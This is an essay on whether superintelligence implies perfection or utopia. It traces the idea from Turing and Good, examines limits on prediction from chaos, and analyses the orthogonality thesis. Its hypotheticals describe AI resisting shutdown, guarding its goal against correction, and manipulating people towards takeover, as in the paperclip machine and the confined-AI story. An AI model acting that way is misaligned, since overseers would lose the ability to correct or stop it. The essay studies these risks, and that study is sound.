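# Does superintelligence imply perfection or utopia? The arguments and the pictures of posthuman futures

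## The argument from superintelligence to utopia, and its terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People who use the word today mostly mean an artificial mind. Some expect such a mind to bring disaster. Many others expect it to be wise and good as well as clever, and think it would end disease, poverty and war and leave something like a perfect world. This hopeful view combines claims about knowledge, motives, societies and the end of history, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting the rest.

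### Where the idea came from

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if people stayed in control by cutting the power at the right moments, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Pigs or rats might in theory supersede humanity too, but people have lived beside them for so long that they no longer worry about it. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote". The talk does not discuss whether such a machine would be good.

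The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism that most later writing relies on. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. (According to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good had already described the process in 1959.) Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and believed that human survival depended on building it early. The paper's most famous sentence calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided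 that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes that condition. Other writers omit it. The quotation in Bostrom (2005), *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, stops just before the condition, which makes Good's forecast read as unconditional.

Transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people past their physical and mental limits, combined the idea of a thinking machine with much older hopes. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word, in 1927 according to Bostrom and in 1957 according to the anthropologist Abou Farman. In the 1960s the physics teacher Robert Ettinger proposed freezing the dead until medicine could revive them. The futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, described the "transhuman" as a transitional human on the way to posthumanity. In 1988 Max More and Tom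 Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, and a Californian circle formed around it. The writer Vernor Vinge took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. According to Farman's *Transhumanism* (2022), adherents on the movement's more speculative side regard a superintelligent civilisation as part of the purpose towards which the universe is unfolding.

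### Terms

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is comparative, so a mind can greatly exceed every human and still be nowhere near knowing everything. An earlier definition, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003), required an intellect to be far better than the most capable people at almost everything, including scientific creativity, social skills and "general wisdom". It excluded the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing, and the scientific community, which is too loosely connected to count as a single intellect. If being wise includes caring about the right things, the 2003 definition makes every superintelligence good, but the enormously capable machine that somebody actually builds might not qualify as one. The 2014 definition avoids this problem because it refers only to cognitive performance.

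A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. An artificial superintelligence built by people would qualify, and so would a person who lived for two thousand years without becoming more intelligent.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If someone wants a degree to get a job, and the job for the salary, neither the degree nor the job is a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent might have no final goal beyond counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be.

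"Perfection" in a mind can mean knowing everything, being able to do everything, or being wholly good. Believers have often ascribed all three to God, which may be why they seem to belong together. In ordinary life, a person can easily improve in one without improving in the others. For example, a locksmith who learns to open every door in the city does not become more honest as a result.

The terms "utopia" and "eutopia" describe worlds rather than minds. Thomas More coined "utopia" as the title of his 1516 book, from Greek parts meaning "no place". MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that the word now suggests something perfect, unique or out of reach, and people often picture a utopia as complete and unchanging. "Eutopia" uses the Greek root for "good" or "well" and is a less demanding standard. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and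 William MacAskill, defines it relative to a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define a scale for the value of futures. A eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. Extinction therefore has a value of zero, and it would be right to give up a future 40% as good as a eutopia for an even chance of eutopia, even if losing the toss meant extinction. The scale is relative to what humanity could have had. A world of a hundred billion happy and free people, at peace and with nature restored, would be wonderful by any present standard, but it might still be less than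 half as good as a eutopia if something enormously better was achievable.

### The five steps

These terms let us state the hopeful expectation as a chain of five claims. Each can be false while the other four are true, as the invented example under it shows.

1. A superintelligence would know, and be able to do, nearly everything.

In one hypothetical case, a machine understands epidemics better than every doctor alive. A new virus gets loose in a port, and where it spreads next depends on who sat beside whom on that morning's ferry, which nobody recorded. Most of what the machine would need to know is similarly unavailable. The machine knows what is good and wants it, and it would build and keep a splendid world if it had enough knowledge and power, but it never does.

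2. It would therefore know what is good.

The owners of an empty planet ask their machine whether to settle it with a few very long lives or a great many short ones. The machine can forecast every consequence of both plans, down to individual conversations, and would carry out the better one, but it cannot tell which one is better.

3. Knowing the good, it would want it.

An engineering machine could write the best essay in existence on why it is wrong to drown a fishing village and still drown the village if its only final goal were a deeper harbour.

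4. Wanting the good and having great power, it would make a near-best world.

The citizens of a world republic vote to keep their machine out of public affairs. The machine could overrule them in an afternoon, but it correctly believes that doing so would be wrong. It continues to answer questions about the weather, and the republic remains as muddled as before.

5. That world would last as a final state.

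A machine and the people it serves make a near-best world, and for three centuries hardly anyone wants to change it. Then their descendants redesign themselves into creatures with different needs. The old arrangements no longer suit them, so the work of making a near-best world starts again.

The first three claims concern the perfection of minds, and the last two the perfection of worlds. The fourth requires only a eutopia. The fifth adds the finality that people associate with the older word, utopia. A eutopia and finality can conflict, since the best world might keep changing.

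Brief accounts of why superintelligence would lead to utopia tend to skip the steps between being able to solve a problem and solving it. On the blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly lists five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon. The last two are that intelligence can expand without limit and that an exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems. The list doesn't cover what the machine would count as a problem or whether it would care. Moorhouse and MacAskill separate these two questions in *Better Futures*, which includes, as one possible route to a near-best future, a society run by AI systems that converge on the right moral view and are also motivated to act on it.

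If a step in the argument fails, we lose one reason to believe the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. If the harbour machine's builders had given it a better goal, for example, the village would have survived whether or not moral knowledge can motivate a mind.

### Necessarily, probably, or only by design

People who agree that superintelligence leads to a perfect world can still mean very different things by "leads to".

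On the strongest reading of the argument, any superintelligence must be good. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky believed this when young, and has described the belief in two essays on the site Read the Sequences. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls being sure that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence. When somebody then asked how anyone could know that it would be moral, he concluded that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality". He reasoned that working out a code of ethics had taken intelligence, and that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee.

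*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the fuller argument of 1997. Suppose life has no meaning. Then no outcome is better than any other, and the possibility drops out of every calculation about what to do. That leaves the case in which life does have a meaning. Humans have argued about what it is for millennia without settling it, so the problem is probably too hard for them, and they need a superintelligence to solve it. And any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound by the answer, because Yudkowsky thought of "should" as a sort of pure compellingness that acts on whoever grasps it. Yudkowsky has long since disowned all of this. Philosophers who discuss the necessary version usually build it from two parts: moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right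 necessarily brings a reason or motive to do it. Leonard Dung sets out that combination, and rejects it as an objection to the orthogonality thesis, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*

A more cautious claim is that a good outcome is likely. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on how AI might come to share human values, proposes that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. The AI would be aligned with the moral truth itself, regardless of what its designers wanted, and this depends on the AI being a genuine moral agent. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the computer scientist Yorick Wilks gave a different reason for hope. He observed that most human religions have worshipped humanity's creator, and suggested that a superintelligence might feel similarly about the people who made it,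 even while realising that they were less intelligent. He thought this at least as plausible as the opposite assumption. This hope is narrower, though, because a machine could revere its makers without knowing or wanting what is good in general.

Even if each of the five steps is probable, all five together may not be. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 59% (0.9⁵). At 80% a step, the figure is about 33%. To be 90% confident of all five, a person has to be about 98% confident of each.

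The weakest version is that a near-best world follows only if designers aim at it. Bostrom held something close to this in 2003. He granted most of the first step, supposing that the first superintelligence might be able to bring about almost any outcome, and he granted the second "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He departed from the hopeful argument at the third step, because a machine's original motives are set by its designers rather than by its intelligence. He expected a machine with a friendly top goal to keep it and to help with nearly any problem people have, from poverty to ageing. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the aiming from designers to a whole society. They point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are everywhere because people set out to build them.

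Different evidence counts against each version. One coherent example of a wicked superintelligence would refute the claim of necessity, even if nobody ever built it. The same example would not refute "probably", which depends on how common such minds would be among those people are likely to make. To refute "only if designers aim at it", a critic would have to show that a near-best world could come about without anyone aiming at it. That version also allows that designers could aim at such a world and fail. Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team that makes one large mistake in the machine's goals, and also a subtler failure in which the machine creates a world that looks desirable to people now but is a "false utopia", with things essential to human flourishing lost for good.

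## Limits on what a superintelligence could know and do

The hopeful argument begins with the claim that a superintelligence would know, and be able to do, nearly everything. The classic support for this claim is a thought experiment from 1814, in which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant. If it could also analyse all this, it would be certain of everything, past and future. On this view, people fail to foresee events only because they lack data and brainpower, and a mind with enough of both could excel at anything.

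In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reject that inference. Their essay introduces a series on chaos theory for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They use "superintelligence" to mean a more capable mind than Bostrom does, one that can have any amount of intelligence, memory and computing power but must still obey the laws of physics. Any limit on that mind also applies to every weaker one.

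AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly as children, so a superintelligence could not do better. In chess, it is possible to play much better than humans do. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces, however intelligent they are. Much of the disagreement about step 1 is over how much of the world resembles chess and how much resembles pinball.

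### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to quite different outcomes, even when the system follows exact laws. Any prediction starts with some error, because instruments have finite precision, calculations are rounded, and heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales. Heninger and Johnson point out that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present gives approximate knowledge of its future only for a short time, even if Laplace was right that exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future.

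A simple formula gives the length of that time. Let δ be the error in the first measurement, and let τ be the time in which an error grows by a factor of e, about 2.718. Mathematicians call τ the Lyapunov time. After a time t the error is δe^(t/τ). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon T:

T = τ ln(Δ/δ)

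Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, states the same relation with different letters and one extra constant.

Better measurement extends a forecast very little, because the forecast's range grows only with the logarithm of the instrument's precision. Suppose that errors double every day, which makes τ about 1.44 days, and that the forecaster can tolerate an error a thousand times larger than the initial one. The forecast is then good for about 10 days. An instrument a million times more precise adds 1.44 × ln(1,000,000), or about 20 days, and another millionfold improvement adds another 20. Forecasting a whole year ahead would require an instrument about 10¹⁰⁷ times more precise than the original.

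Heninger and Johnson argue that in simple chaotic systems, the statistics stay predictable even when particular events do not. A forecaster can say how often it rains in Oslo in April without knowing whether it will rain on the 14th. In other chaotic systems, the statistics also drift unpredictably, or settle into one of several patterns depending on how the system started, and then even the averages may be impossible to predict.

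### The pinball calculation

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through the example of a flat, frictionless table with three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Two parallel paths that start a tiny distance d apart strike the disk at angles that differ by at least d/R, because its surface is curved. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart, which is 5d for this table. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹² (about 244 million) in twelve bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. At that point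 one path can strike a disk in the centre while the other misses it.

Heninger takes the width of an atom to be the best precision that physics allows, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. This is too strict for a pinball. The principle limits the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, and an 80-gram steel ball is very heavy by quantum standards. By a rough calculation, a perfect launcher could place the ball to within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres before the uncertainty in its velocity mattered as much as the uncertainty in its position. But making the precision ten million times better only raises the limit from about 12 bounces to about 22.

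AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to people. Neurons can behave chaotically, typically with a Lyapunov time of less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. In a familiar kind of story, a confined AI makes a remark that changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with killer nanofactories. AI Impacts argues that, because of this chaos, no mind could foresee every event in such a chain.

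Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. This is less convincing, because nobody knows, as they admit, whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic noise into behaviour, and because con artists manipulate people without simulating their neurons. According to another AI Impacts page, unpredictable people might still be controllable if the controlling signals arrive faster than the chaos can grow.

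### What weather forecasting shows

Weather is the standard natural example of chaos. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about 10 days detailed simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, explain that in physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow quickly where air is rising and releasing heat, then spread until they affect the largest planetary patterns after about two weeks. The limit may be stricter than the formula implies. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that the equations of fluid motion seem to set a fixed horizon for forecasts, however small the initial error. If so, reducing that error would eventually stop adding days to the forecast.

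Recent weather forecasting also shows how badly people can misjudge the limits of prediction. One estimate held that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on a wide range of measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation. They attribute this success to the absence of fast, small-scale motions from the records, which lets the models learn how those motions usually affect the large-scale weather without inheriting their rapidly growing errors. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the AI model Pangu-Weather in 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days in one-hour steps.

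The old estimate was therefore too high by a factor of more than 10²⁸, but that forecast still stops being useful in its second week. The true limit is disputed, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) puts it at more than double the usual two weeks. A claim that no mind could ever do something deserves more trust when it is derived, as the pinball result is, than when it is based on what current methods seem to need.

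### Limits on computation and action

Chaos defeats a forecaster who lacks information. Some problems stay hard for a mind that has all the information it needs.

Chess gives an example from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play on an n-by-n board takes time that grows exponentially with n, if the fifty-move rule, which keeps games short, is left out. If the work doubled with each extra row, a computer a million times faster could handle a board only about 20 rows larger in the same time, by the same arithmetic as in the weather example. But the theorem is about perfect play on ever larger boards. On the ordinary board, machines have been better than the best humans since 1997 without playing perfectly.

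Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no method solves every case, however fast the computer is or however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a checker could do this, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "loops". The checker would be wrong about the second program either way.

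Ganguly concludes that an agent cannot compute its own prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. The argument combines Turing's result with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. The proof is only a sketch, and it applies only to a method that would work in every such environment. An agent could still find the horizon in a particular case, as Heninger did for one pinball table with a page of geometry.

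Physics limits action as well as knowledge. No known physics lets a signal travel faster than light, although Yudkowsky hoped when he was young that this would be possible. A superintelligence on Earth would learn of an accident on Mars 3 to 22 minutes after it happened, depending on the positions of the planets, and its instructions would take about as long to arrive.

### Planning without prediction

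Heninger argues that the limit on prediction also limits skill, because a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Readers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, criticized this step more than any other. Heninger's own essay contains a counterexample. Professional pinball players mostly avoid the disks by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that return it to them. A reviewer of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* quotes the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue. The limit on prediction is real, but we can infer little from it about the highest possible score.

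The general reason, according to a comment on the same post, is that fast control, good prediction and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. For example, the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if left alone. Control systems that are not especially intelligent hold it in place by reacting quickly.

An agent can also choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable things. For example, a farmer who cannot tell whether July will be dry can build a reservoir. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter imagines an AI that only answers questions and aims to serve its users' interests. Its users would ask it for plans rather than impossible forecasts, and it would offer plans that work without such forecasts. Another commenter observes that people already treat the weather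 this way, by finding ways to handle whatever comes.

Other commenters pointed out that these replies have a limit, because control of a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller keeps watching and adjusting. A superintelligence on Earth could not stabilize a plasma on Mars by remote control, though it could send a machine to do it there. Opponents who react quickly could also undo its small interventions before they add up.

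### How much room is there above human ability?

Another commenter complained that the essay conflates the claim that a superintelligence would not be omniscient with the claim that it would have little room to surpass people. The commenter accepts the first claim but rejects the second. The commenter expects that people will eventually be able to build an AI that matches 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans working together at 100 times normal speed, with trillions of robot bodies. In the commenter's view, such an AI still couldn't predict a pinball's fiftieth bounce, but every existing government and company would be far weaker than it.

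*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos, if it worked, would also rule out things humans already do. People live among chaotic systems too, and they still build bridges and eradicate diseases, because the world also contains a great deal of regularity. A sceptic who claims that a superintelligence could do little better would have to show that humans have already found nearly all of that regularity. That seems very unlikely, given how much more AI models extracted from the decades of weather records that forecasters already had.

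AI Impacts discusses a more careful version of the sceptical view, in which Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less over long time horizons, because detailed prediction fails and people fall back on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because finding good rules of thumb is also difficult, and because people may choose chief executives for their charisma and accept somewhat lower cognitive ability in return. It thinks chaos reduces the advantage of greater intelligence, but not to near zero.

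Superior intelligence also doesn't guarantee success from every starting position. One sceptic on LessWrong argued that an infinitely intelligent player who could act only through moves in the board game Go would still lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. Another commenter replied that an AI has to beat only humans, not physics, and that people are giving it as many advantages as they can.

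### Is intelligence a single scale?

Kevin Kelly, on The Technium, disputes an assumption behind everything so far, that "more intelligent" is a clear comparison. He thinks intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, and that the mixture differs between species. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody has found a measure that ranks squirrels, octopuses and gorillas. Kelly therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He predicts that AI will produce many strange new minds that exceed people in some ways, but that no single one will do everything better, just as no single machine outperforms an average person at every physical task.

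The observation about animals is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Height and weight are separate scales, yet one person can be both taller and heavier than another. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, which makes sense without an overall score. To rule out such superiority, Kelly needs a further claim, borrowed from engineering, that a design cannot optimise every dimension at once. That may well be true, and it implies that a general mind will lose to specialised tools at their own jobs, but a superintelligence only has to beat humans. The human brain is also a compromise, since it has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a machine the size of a warehouse can be designed with different trade-offs.

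Kelly's attack on "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress, is a stronger objection to step 1. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Someone has to run experiments, and those on living cells take days or years. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, so someone still has to check them against reality. Kelly goes too far in claiming that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider, since clever people often find new things in old data. But the vaccine example from the pinball discussion supports his main point. People can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but may then need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. A mind that designed it instantly would save two days. To save more,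 it would have to find better ways of testing or persuade people to accept less testing.

Kelly admits that he could be wrong about all this, and puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a more precise version of the view that intelligence has many dimensions. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no single correct way to weight them, so one scoring system might put a machine's general intelligence at 3.56 and another, equally reasonable, would give a very different number.

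Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the degree that it does not. Because AI differs from the brain in architecture and history, they expect it to combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly will then mislabel it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments in which the programs responded consistently to real features of the images that humans cannot see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence.

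They therefore expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. We cannot infer from a single ridiculous mistake that a system is unintelligent, or from a brilliant IQ test score that it is good at anything else. They also think that AI with superhuman strengths and lasting gaps is much more likely than a general superintelligence. How far this forecast holds will depend on how quickly developers close the gaps that matter to them.

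Current AI systems are much better at some research tasks than others, but they are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how well the company's coding agents do research tasks without human help. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

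The contrast between 79% and 25% is weaker evidence for strange intelligence than it may look, because people, too, may find it easier to watch a training run than to write serving code. The figures include no human success rates for comparison. They do show that a system's success at one part of a job is a poor guide to its success at the next.

### What "far better than human" includes

A machine could meet Bostrom's definition by doing better science than any university, running factories better than any company and finding patterns that people have missed in existing records. It could still be unable to predict the day of a storm three months away, or the result of an experiment that nobody has run. It might occasionally fail at something a child finds easy, because the definition requires it to outperform humans only in "virtually all domains". No theorem about chaos or computation settles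 whether its knowledge would extend to morality.

The lack of omniscience weakens the hopeful argument less than it might seem to. Neither doctors nor a superintelligence would need to predict the flight of every mosquito to end malaria. A superintelligence would need something like Laplace's knowledge only if it meant to design a near-best world in full detail and then leave it to run. Even at technological maturity, when control over nature is close to the greatest possible, the weather and people's behavior would still change in ways nobody had foreseen. A world that depended on a superintelligence's skill would therefore need it, or someone else, to keep making corrections.

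## Whether intelligence settles an agent's goals

A superintelligence that kept correcting the world would change it to suit its own goals. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, its intelligence would not guarantee that those goals were sensible or humane. Many people assume otherwise, because they think a mind clever enough to end every disease would be too clever to want something stupid or cruel.

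### What the thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Each point on a graph with these axes represents an agent with a particular level of intelligence and a particular final goal, and Bostrom's thesis is that nearly all of these agents could exist. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

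The graph shows which agents are possible, not how many of each kind anyone will build. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and a reader who takes the word that way will think Bostrom has shown that intelligence and goodness are unrelated in practice. In a footnote, Bostrom describes the thesis as a claim about logical possibility and adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard.

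The best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became superintelligent, it would find ways to make paperclips out of almost anything, including people. It would do this to get their atoms, not out of hatred. It would also want to stop people from switching it off, because then it could make no more paperclips. Bostrom calls such aims convergent instrumental goals. Survival, resources and better technology help with almost any final goal, so agents that want very different things are likely to pursue them. Even a machine that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to turn the whole planet into computers.

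People find it hard to believe that a highly intelligent mind could have goals very unlike ours, and Bostrom thinks this is because the only highly intelligent minds they know are human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem utterly different, but their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which the covers of old science fiction magazines show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably gave the alien human desires without considering whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

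Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence" also lets him avoid some old disputes about reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this is irrational. Bostrom does not need to take a side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, including at scheduling painful events for Tuesdays.

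The thesis also fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action always requires some desire. If Hume was right, no discovery about what is good could by itself give a machine a new motive. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

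### Why an agent would usually keep its goal

The main reason to doubt that a superintelligence with a silly goal would outgrow it, as people often do, is an argument about how an agent would decide whether to change its goals. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) sets out this argument step by step in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

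Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has not changed its goal yet, so it judges both options by how many paperclips would result. It predicts that if it switched, its future self would look after wetlands instead of factories and there would be fewer paperclips. It therefore keeps its current goal, and it also has a reason to stop anyone else from changing it.

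People sometimes reason in the same way. A father might refuse a pill that would make him stop loving his children and happily devote himself to collecting stamps. He would not regret the change afterwards, but he makes the decision while he still loves them.

The argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will constantly drop and replace its subgoals as it learns more. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory and found that even when an agent's desires are selected at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them. This is only a bias, and it has several exceptions.

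Häggström imagines that a stronger machine, which cares about ecosystems, captures the paperclip machine and can read its code. The stronger machine orders the captive to adopt the same goal as itself. If the captive refuses, the stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the captive obeys, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The captive works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

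In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) work out when it would make sense for a machine to change its own goals. In one example, a machine wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. Once she has been nice, the machine gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she is mean. The machine would do better if it could visibly rewrite its goals so that it cared about keeping promises. Such a change normally requires that the machine expects it to serve its old goal, that the machine cares how others treat it, and that others can at least partly observe its goals.

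A machine far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goal. But Miller and colleagues expect almost nothing of the original goals to survive among many closely matched machines. Each machine could gain a small advantage by giving up a little of its goal to influence the others better, and those that refused would die out. The survivors would end up with nearly the same goal. Intelligent agents could converge this way without any moral insight, and the goal they share need not be good.

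More basically, the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its goal of making paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. The goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. This makes goal preservation almost true by definition, and Häggström later admits that the answer is partly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The answer also leaves open whether the machines people actually build will have unconditional goals or goals that last only until the machine finds something worthier.

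The argument works best for an agent that knows exactly what it wants and controls what happens to its own mind. Bostrom suggests that people may let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. People also choose to become parents even though they expect parenthood to change what they care about. An AI system might be similarly unclear about its goals, and developers who can still retrain it might change those goals whether or not it would agree.

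### What someone who denies the thesis has to believe

Stuart Armstrong gives the longest direct defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He starts by observing that highly intelligent scientists have had very different characters. Charles Darwin was humane, Isaac Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme, was far worse than either. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complicated for any agent to use. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

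Armstrong argues by listing what anyone who denies this must accept. If no highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal G, then a being that wanted G and had unlimited time, intelligence and resources would still fail to design an efficient machine to pursue it that could run in our universe. A human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to build the machine. No training or evolution could produce such a machine either. And a whole rich society that set out to achieve G directly could not do so efficiently, because a society can also count as an intelligent agent. Armstrong finds this last claim especially hard to reconcile with what we know about people.

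This concerns only which agents could exist, and humans might still be unable to build them. Armstrong therefore suggests several ways they might succeed. One starts from human goals, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If people can build a human-level AI at all, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had. Another uses threats. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. A designer could build the same arrangement into a single program, in which a simple part checks progress towards G and punishes a cleverer part, whose goal is to survive, if progress is too slow. The program as a whole would then pursue G.

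The most persuasive of these constructions involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect it to a human-level machine whose goal is G. The machine would query the oracle about each available action and choose the one that best achieved G, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who objects that an oracle would refuse to help with bad plans would have to show that nobody could build one that simply answered, and accurate prediction does not seem to depend on caring what people do with it.

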